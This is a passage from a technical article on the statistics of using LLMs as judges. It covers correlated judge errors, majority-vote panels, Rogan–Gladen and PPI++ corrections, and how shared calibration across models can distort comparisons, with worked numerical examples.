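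This is good evidence that Grok's grading tendencies didn't create the effect. It doesn't rule out a mistake that both judges made more often when the question contained the irrelevant passage, although the worked solutions made such a mistake less likely. On another set of responses, which a fixed rule could grade, Akimitsu found a larger drop of 21.0 points. That makes it less likely that the judges' errors created the effect, but because the responses were different, the comparison can't show whether the judges' grades understated it.

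Even judges with very different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no explanation. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Many of the verdicts were quality ratings, so some of the "errors" may reflect a standard that the models share but the human raters don't.

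### When two judges agree on a winner

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested whether agreement between judges from different companies can substitute for human votes. Five judges compared pairs of replies from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that each had a human vote. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance but dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results. They predicted that the judges' rank correlations with the human ranking would have a median above 0.8, but the median was 0.67, with a range of 0.17 to 0.89.

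The researchers then looked at 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically clear winner. They checked how often three inexpensive judges, alone or in agreement, reached a clear conclusion and whether it matched the human result.

| Source of the conclusion | Clear conclusions (of 23) | Match the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
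| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Luna and Haiku agree | 8 | 7 |
| Luna and Flash-Lite agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of conclusions that matched the human votes from 80% to 90%. All of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's wrong conclusions, and when Luna was one of the two judges, only 8 of the 23 pairs still had a conclusion. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help because each had one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. Without human votes, an evaluator who saw two judges agree couldn't tell whether the agreement had filtered out errors or the judges shared one.

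Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The study also concerns preferences rather than correctness, so a judge that disagreed with a voter may have noticed a factual mistake the voter missed. Judges that compare a final answer with a reference answer may well agree more often and for better reasons.

### Panels and majority votes

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Shared errors remove much of this benefit. If all three are wrong about the same 10% of answers, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

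Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. In the first three tests in the table, the models judge the logical relation between short texts, and each question has 100 human labels. In the fourth, RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
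| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for repeated verdicts, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number with this correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

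People often disagree about the questions in MNLI, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible. Such disagreement can't explain the whole problem, because the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent judges on RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut.

A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the majority did better than a judge picked at random. But majority voting increases errors on any type of answer that most judges usually get wrong. Three judges with Gemma 3 1B's false acceptance rate of 78.6% and independent errors would accept 88% of incorrect answers by majority vote.

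### Estimating error rates from verdicts alone

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. Their latent-class model treats each answer's correctness as a hidden class and estimates the success rate and error rates that best explain the verdicts.

The basic model assumes that judges' errors are independent once the answer's true correctness is fixed. Among incorrect answers, for example, knowing that judge A accepted one must not make it any more likely that judge B did. If this holds, two judges agree more often than chance only because both can partly tell right from wrong. The covariance of their verdicts measures this. It is the share of answers both accept minus the product of their acceptance rates, and it equals

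θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B.

Suppose the covariance is 0.16 for judges A and B, but 0.08 for A and C and for B and C. The term θ(1 − θ) is the same for all three pairs, so A and B must have the same J, and C's must be half as large. Three judges can produce eight patterns of acceptance and rejection, which gives seven independent frequencies, just enough to solve for the seven unknowns (θ, three sensitivities and three specificities). The evaluator also has to assume that the judges are better than chance, because otherwise the labels "correct" and "incorrect" could be swapped.

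A program can first treat the majority verdicts as the truth and calculate each judge's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

The method fails when judges make the same errors. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and three judges accept all 600 plus the same 60 incorrect ones. Three perfect judges would give the same verdicts if those 660 answers were all correct. The method therefore reports a success rate of 66% instead of 60%, and no judge errors. No other calculation from these verdicts alone could do better. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that language models share training data and methods, so their errors may depend on one another in any way. Without the independence assumption, the verdicts no longer determine the error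 rates.

Zhang and Martinez tested the basic model by treating one judge's repeated verdicts as if they came from separate judges. The basic model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, by a median of 31 points. Its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method labeled 70.7% of the MNLI questions correctly, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote did.

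Other models allow for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates which judges tend to agree for reasons other than the truth. Zhang and Martinez add one parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, and their model requires at least five verdicts per answer. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, their 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the labeled value about 90% of the time. But the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, too wide to be much use for correcting a success rate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 and ten verdicts per answer, the model still estimated the sum of the two error rates at about 15% when it was 25%.

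Adding human labels for 10% of the answers helped much more. For judges that were better than chance, it reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.2 points to 2.7. An ordinary random sample would probably help somewhat less, because Zhang and Martinez chose a labeled set with nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set.

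## Correcting a success rate with a labelled sample

An evaluator can use human labels to check whether a judge is good enough and to estimate the true success rate from the judged one.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Suppose a judge accepts 621 of a model's 1,000 answers. On a separate calibration set, it accepts 85 of 100 correct answers and 3 of 100 incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 97% and a J of 0.82. The judged rate should then be 3% plus 0.82 times the true rate, so the estimated true rate is (62.1 − 3)/0.82, or about 72%. In symbols, solving p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ for θ gives

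θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

As a check, if 721 answers are correct and 279 are incorrect, the judge should accept about 613 of the correct ones and 8 of the incorrect ones, or 621 in total. These numbers are close to those of the strict legal judge in *Beyond Case Law*.

The formula comes from medicine. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common the disease is. Rogan and Gladen showed this and gave the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For an LLM judge, a correct answer corresponds to having the disease, and the judge's acceptance to a positive result.

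*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the earlier study's small sample of uninfected people. A similar problem arises with very hard benchmarks, where few answers are correct and the uncertainty in the corrected success rate comes mostly from uncertainty about the judge's false acceptance rate.

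The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge in the example accepted only 2% of the answers on a hard benchmark, the estimated success rate would be −1.2%, because a 3% false acceptance rate alone should have produced more than 2% acceptances. Chance may explain a slightly negative estimate, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates from the calibration sample don't apply to the test. Reporting such an estimate as zero would hide the problem.

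### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the test has only 1,000 answers and because the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates from only 200 labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for both. With n test answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

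where the evaluator fills in the estimated values.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value in the example | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test answers | p(1 − p)/n | 0.000235 | 26% |
| 100 incorrect calibration answers | (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ | 0.000023 | 2% |
| 100 correct calibration answers | θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ | 0.000662 | 72% |

Adding the terms, dividing by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 65% to 79%. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate runs from 59% to 65% and does not include the corrected estimate of 72%. The corrected interval is more than twice as wide, mostly because the evaluator isn't sure how often this judge rejects correct answers. Even an unlimited test set would narrow the interval only from ±7.3 points to ±6.3.

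This simple interval is unreliable for small samples. Suppose the judge rejects all 30 incorrect answers in a calibration set. The estimated specificity is then 100%, the term q₀(1 − q₀) is zero, and the formula treats the specificity as known exactly. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval is known to perform poorly because of its normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which adds one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group of calibration answers and about two of each to the test set. It also shifts the interval's center slightly. With the 30 incorrect answers above, the specificity becomes 31/32, or 97%. In the main example, the interval changes only slightly, to about 65% to 80%.

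Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70%, 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every true success rate they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with people's choices as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. The correction removed the bias, but the estimates were fairly imprecise, with intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

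The method is fragile when J is low because the variance of the corrected rate includes a division by J². With a J of 0.2, an error of one point in the judged rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites an older finding from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The paper recommends that evaluators with a low J treat every estimate with more caution instead of just switching to another correction method.

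### Choosing which answers to label

In the main example, the correct calibration answers account for 72% of the variance and the incorrect ones for 2%. An evaluator with 200 labels would therefore do better to label more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

The labelled sample needs more correct answers when the judged success rate is high, because the judge's sensitivity then affects more of the test. It also needs more when the judge rejects correct answers more often than it accepts incorrect ones, because an error rate near zero is easier to estimate precisely than a larger one. Here the ratio of incorrect to correct answers is 0.61 × √(0.03/0.15), or 0.27, which means labelling about 157 correct answers and 43 incorrect ones. This narrows the interval from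 ±7.3 points to ±6.4.

The rule requires the error rates that the labels are meant to measure, so Lee and colleagues first estimate them from a small pilot, for example of ten correct and ten incorrect answers. If the judge accepts nine of the ten correct answers and rejects all ten incorrect ones, adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group gives estimated error rates of 2/12 and 1/12. The rule then gives a split of 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers. The pilot estimates are crude, but the resulting interval is ±6.5 points, nearly as narrow as with the ideal split.

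The scheme is less useful than it may seem, because it requires a pool of answers that people have already graded. If people have yet to grade the answers, a random sample of 200 from this model would contain about 144 correct and 56 incorrect answers, and would also give a margin of about ±6.5 points. Adaptive allocation helps most when the pool's mix of correct and incorrect answers is very different from the ideal one.

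### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judged rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator labels a random sample of the tested model's answers, subtracts the judge's verdict from the human label for each answer, and adds the average difference to the judged rate.

Suppose the model in the example answers 1,200 questions. People label 200 of the answers, drawn at random, and the judge accepts 621 of the other 1,000. The labeled sample looks like this:

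| | Actually correct | Actually incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 122 | 2 | 124 |
| Judge rejects | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The human label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the judge's verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Subtracting the verdict from the label gives +1 for each of the 22 false rejections, −1 for each of the 2 false acceptances and 0 for every other answer. The average difference is 20/200, or 10 percentage points. Adding this to the judged rate of 62.1% gives a corrected rate of 72.1%.

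The estimate is right on average even if the judge is very inaccurate, because the labelled sample measures the judge's net error. The judge's quality affects only the width of the interval. The variance is p(1 − p)/n plus the variance of the differences between the judge's grades and the labels divided by the number of labels, which here gives an interval of ±5.5 points. With a perfect judge, every difference would be zero, and the 1,000 unlabelled answers would be as informative as labelled ones.

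Using a poor judge can give a wider interval than using no judge. If a judge misgrades 30% of the answers, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, the differences between its grades and the human labels have a variance of 0.30. The human labels have a variance of at most 0.25, so an evaluator would get a narrower interval by ignoring the judge and reporting the success rate in the labelled sample.

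### Giving the judge the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight λ. Their estimate of a success rate is

(human success rate in the labeled sample) + λ × (judged rate on the unlabeled answers − judged rate on the labeled ones).

With λ = 1 the estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The term in parentheses shows whether the labeled sample happened to be unusual. Suppose 74% of the labeled answers were correct and the judge accepted 64% of them, compared with 62.1% of the unlabeled ones. The model probably did a little better than usual on the labeled questions, so the estimate should be a little below 74%, and λ determines how far below.

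For a success rate, the weight that minimizes the variance is

λ = Cov(human label, verdict) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(verdict)],

where m is the number of labeled answers and n the number of unlabeled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show what this means when verdicts are yes or no. In the sample above, 98% of the accepted answers are correct, but so are 29% of the rejected ones. An acceptance thus raises the chance that an answer is correct by 69 points, not 100. Multiplying 0.69 by n/(n + m), which allows for the noise in the labeled sample's own verdicts, gives a λ of 0.58. In the lucky sample, a weight of about that size would lower the estimate from 74% to 72.9%.

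All of the intervals below use the same 200 random labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 72.0% | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72.1% | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.1% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 72.1% | ±4.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is the widest because the method uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, not the fact that 72% of a random sample turned out to be correct. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two variances are equal. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible for standard estimators that use only these labels and verdicts.

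The difference in interval width is largest for poor judges. In simulations where the judge was right 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, Chen and colleagues found that the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to predict people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. When a tenth of the comparisons had human votes, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

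Even the PPI++ intervals were no narrower than those from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which would be about 25 points wide. These judges were weak, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts contained little information for any method to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between human labels and verdicts: a judge is worth using if this is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.56 for the judge in the main example and between about 0.02 and 0.22 for the judges in the Claude comparisons.

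The theory behind PPI++ assumes many labels. With few labels, the evaluator has to estimate the weight λ from the same small sample that λ is supposed to improve, and a bad estimate can make the result unstable. Arawjo's software pulls the estimated λ toward a safer value, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is, and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

An LLM judge's verdicts can make an estimate more precise even when the human-labeled sample is small. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated the share of the top four product search results that were relevant. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labeled searches cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labeling 18 more searches by hand would have. Using 60,000 unlabeled searches was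 hardly better than using 3,000, because with 3,000 nearly all the remaining uncertainty already came from the human labels.

### What each method assumes

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They disagree because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from.

If the labels are a random sample of the tested answers, all three methods are valid in large samples and PPI++ is the most precise. But human labels are expensive, and evaluators often want to use a set they already have. The share of correct answers in that set may differ from the share in the test, or its answers may be easier or harder to grade. The next table shows each method's average estimate if the true success rate is 72%, the judge accepts 62.1% of the tested answers, and the evaluator uses 200 labels.

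| Source of the labels | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the tested answers | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Older set: 40% correct, same judge error rates | 72% | 66% | 58% |
| Older set: 72% correct, but sensitivity is 95% | 64% | 65% | 67% |

In the second row, the judge behaves the same way on both sets, but the older set has fewer correct answers for it to reject. The average gap between human label and verdict there is therefore 4 points instead of 10, so ordinary prediction-powered inference adds too little. PPI++ does even worse because it starts from the older set's human success rate of 40%. Rogan–Gladen is unaffected because it uses only the judge's behavior within each class. Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that, when only the share of correct answers differed between the two sets, Rogan–Gladen was the only method they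 compared that remained unbiased.

Rogan–Gladen does assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration and test sets, and the third row shows what happens when they differ. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers in the calibration set but only 85% in the test set, the method corrects for too few false rejections. The other methods fail too, and PPI++ comes closest only because the older calibration set happens to have the same share of correct answers as the test set.

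An evaluator who can label a random sample of the tested answers should therefore use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the labels come from an older calibration set, provided the judge's error rates are the same on that set and on the tested answers. This is a strong assumption, and it is even riskier if the calibration labels come from a different model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ties Rogan–Gladen calibration to the judge and PPI++ calibration to the model under test.

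If the evaluator knows why the error rates differ, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group of answers separately and averaging the results. In the earlier example, the judge was less sensitive on hard problems, and true success rates of 80% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones became judged rates of 78% and 34%. Correcting each group with its own error rates recovers the true rates, which average 60% if the test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Correcting the whole test with error rates measured only on easy problems would give 54%, which is farther from the truth than the uncorrected 56%. However, separate corrections need enough labels in every group, so dividing the answers too finely makes each estimate very uncertain.

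Grading with partial credit requires more labels for a similar reason. For a proof graded from 0 to 7, the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each of the eight grades to proofs that deserve each grade, which involves 56 error rates instead of 2. Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated papers with six possible grades and 200 labels. The simulated judge gave too many middling grades, and the correction removed most of that bias. But the corrected counts varied more between simulations than the uncorrected counts did, and more than three times as much for the two middle grades. They suggest merging rare grades.

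None of these methods corrects mistakes in the labels themselves, including those that come from faulty reference answers.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the same data. The evaluator looks for the success rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed counts most probable. For the sample of 200 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled answers, this means maximizing

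122 log(θq₁) + 22 log(θ(1 − q₁)) + 2 log((1 − θ)(1 − q₀)) + 54 log((1 − θ)q₀) + 621 log p + 379 log(1 − p),

where p again stands for θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Each number is a count from the example, multiplied by the logarithm of its probability. The first four terms come from the labeled answers and the last two from the unlabeled ones. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the result is as precise as PPI++.

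With few labels, the best fit can involve implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* prevents this by limiting each error rate to a plausible range. By default, the range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled answers, with every error rate assumed equally likely beforehand. In the example, the ranges are roughly 81% to 88% for sensitivity and 91% to 98% for specificity. The best-fitting values already lie inside these ranges, so the limits don't change the result. They matter when the labelled sample is small and the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers would otherwise move the estimates outside the ranges.

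The limits reduce the variance but introduce some bias if the true error rates lie outside them, which is a real possibility with 75% intervals. In the paper's experiments, the method gave a modest net gain, lowering the mean squared error by up to about 9% (about 5% in typical error). A version that also groups answers by the judge's confidence, and allows different error rates in each group, lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% (roughly 16% in typical error). The gains were largest with few labels. Much of the larger gain seems to come from accounting for the judge making more mistakes on some answers than on others. It makes sense that the limits alone help less, since they come from the same human labels and add no new information about the judge.

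### Treating the judge as one grader among several

UK AISI researchers take a broader approach. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian regression in which the LLM judge and the human labelers are all graders whose habits the model estimates. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version would be

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect.

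The grader effect shows whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than people. The model effect shows which tested model does better, and the last term shows whether a grader favors a particular model, such as one from its own developer. The evaluator can add effects for individual questions or for the length of an answer. The analysis gives a range of plausible values for every effect, so it covers both the models' performance and the judge's biases.

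The framework can also handle several graders. In one example, three people and three LLM judges grade the answers. The regression estimates an average strictness for each type of grader and treats individual graders as variations around the average for their type. The estimate for a person who graded only a few answers therefore draws partly on the other people's grades.

Dubois and colleagues also show how to find out why graders disagree. In an example with scores from 1 to 10, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which would normally suggest that the grades were useless. When they subtracted each grader's estimated strictness and simulated the scores again, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement came from the LLM judges giving consistently lower scores, which is much easier to correct than random grading. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a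 later version of the work, presents such simulations as a way to explore these questions without rerunning the evaluation.

All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it corrects real judges. The correction also depends on the form of the regression. If people accept 72% of one model's answers and the judge accepts 62.1%, the judge is stricter by 0.45 on the log-odds scale. If the judge then accepts 30% of a second model's answers, a regression with only a grader effect and a model effect would add back the 0.45 and estimate the second model's true rate at 40%. Rogan–Gladen, with the error rates from the main example, gives 33%. Both corrections recover the first model's 72%, and only human labels on the second model's answers could show which estimate is closer to its true rate.

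An effect that looks small on the log-odds scale can also matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention of treating a difference between graders as negligible if it is less than about 0.18 in either direction. A shift of 0.18 would change a success rate from 50% to 54.5%, and leading models often differ by less than that. An evaluator should convert estimated effects to success rates before deciding that a judge's bias is too small to correct.

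## What correction costs and when it misleads a comparison

An evaluator who has human labels could estimate the success rate from them alone. Correcting a judge is worthwhile only if adding its verdicts makes that estimate more precise, and the possible gain in precision is limited.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that n labels combined with any number of judge verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, with both coded as 1 or 0. ρ² is the share of the variance in correctness that the verdicts account for. Unlimited verdicts remove that share of the uncertainty, and only more labels can reduce the rest. In the main example of the previous section, ρ² is 0.56, so the 200 labels could be worth at most about 460 with unlimited verdicts. With only 1,000 unlabeled answers, they are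 worth about 380.

The limit applies to every unbiased estimator that uses only labels and verdicts. Grouping answers, for example by difficulty, may do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues found that using the judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels.

The saving is smaller when the judge is no better than the model it grades. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so a label used with the judge's verdicts is worth at most two labels used without them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and the judge misgrades 20. The verdicts are most informative if all 20 errors are false rejections. Even then, only half of the 40 answers the judge rejects are incorrect, so ρ² is 0.375 and a label is worth at most 1.6. If the errors are split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections, a label is worth at most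 1.16.

This condition probably holds when an older model judges a newer, stronger one and judging is about as hard as answering. In tests on MMLU, the factor stayed below two even for some models weaker than the judge, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two for all six chatbots that GPT-4 judged on MT-Bench. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

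High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct and a judge accepts a random 95% of all the answers. Its verdicts match the truth on 90.5% of the answers and give the right success rate, but they are useless for correction because they are uncorrelated with whether an answer is correct (ρ = 0).

A judge can exceed the factor-of-two limit if its task is much easier than the model's. Comparing a final answer with a reference answer is often much easier, since the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. For the short-answer judge built by Luong and colleagues, the error counts give a ρ² of 0.95, so one label used with the judge's grades could give as much precision as about 20 labels alone. The same judge may lose this advantage without a reference answer. To produce high error rates without changing the judge, Zhang and Martinez used a condition that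 corresponds to having no reference answer.

### What recent judges save in practice

Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's multiple-choice answers without the answer key, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model. They compared how many labels a Rogan–Gladen correction needs with how many a direct estimate of the same precision needs. The calculation favored the judge because it assumed unlimited free verdicts and an ideal split between correct and incorrect answers. Even so, using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

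The best case was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where a label used for calibration was worth 1.45 labels used directly. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, a calibration label was worth only 0.25 labels used directly, despite 84% agreement.

PPI++ would do better because it also uses the success rate in the labeled sample. With unlimited judge verdicts, its precision (the inverse of the variance) is the sum of the precisions of the direct estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same random labels. Each label would therefore give at most as much precision as 2.45 labels in the direct estimate alone in the GPT-5.5 case, and 1.25 in the Claude case. PPI++ could have more than halved the number of labels needed only in the six pairs where Rogan–Gladen already saved labels.

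Lee and colleagues derive a similar threshold. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan–Gladen can beat direct labeling at any success rate. When both are 90%, it does so only for true success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

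Judge verdicts also cost money, so in the six favorable pairs from Choi and colleagues, using the judge lowered the total cost only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. Having an expert grade a hard answer could well cost more than that, but the calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to label.

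### Reusing one calibration set for several models

Sharing calibration between models seems to reduce labeling much more. Labeling 200 answers from each of ten models takes 2,000 labels. With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can label 200 answers from one model and apply the resulting error rates to all ten. Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both the calibration answers and the answers being evaluated. But the same judge can still make different errors on different models' answers.

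When two models share a calibration set, the corrected difference between them is simply

(p_A − p_B)/J.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by J, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Dividing by J then recovers the true gap. If the error rates differ between the models, part of the measured gap comes from the judge's errors, and dividing by J enlarges that part too.

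Suppose two models, A and B, both have a true success rate of 60%. The judge's specificity is 90% for both, but its sensitivity is 85% for A and 90% for B. The raw scores show a false gap of 3 points. Correcting both scores with B's error rates, which give a J of 0.80, widens the gap to 3.75 points. If specificity were only 50% for both models, J would be 0.40 and the corrected gap would be 7.5 points.

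For any pair of models, using B's error rates to correct A's score gives a bias of

[θ_A × Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) × Δq₀]/J_B,

where Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives this and shows that switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come from B. The only weight λ that then makes PPI++ unbiased under equal error rates is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. With labels from A, the best weight falls toward zero as J falls, so PPI++ relies more and more on the human labels.

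Judging agents may be especially risky, since the judge has to read a record of everything the agent did. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-graded runs by web-browsing agents. Three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with judge error rates measured on the other agents gave results from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably differ from short ones in other ways.

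In the paper's simulation of four agents, a shared correction was biased by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 simulation runs, even though it used exact error rates for the calibration set. Labeling a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. The simulation doesn't show how often a shared correction fails.

### The MMLU-Pro case study

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also tests shared calibration on real answers. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,290 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the models' reasoning without seeing the final answer letters. The paper used the benchmark's answer key instead of human labels.

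Calibration used a random third of the questions, and testing used the rest. Shared Rogan–Gladen used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. Model-specific PPI++ used labels from both models on half of the calibration questions, so it used the same total number of labels. Model-specific Rogan–Gladen used twice as many. The table shows Gemma's success rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

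| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Model-specific Rogan–Gladen | Model-specific PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

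Gemma was better at biology than Qwen, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw difference by the judge's J for Qwen, 0.38, which increased Qwen's lead to about 33 points. The 95% interval for that lead ran from 19 to 49 points, so an evaluator would have been confident that the weaker model was far ahead.

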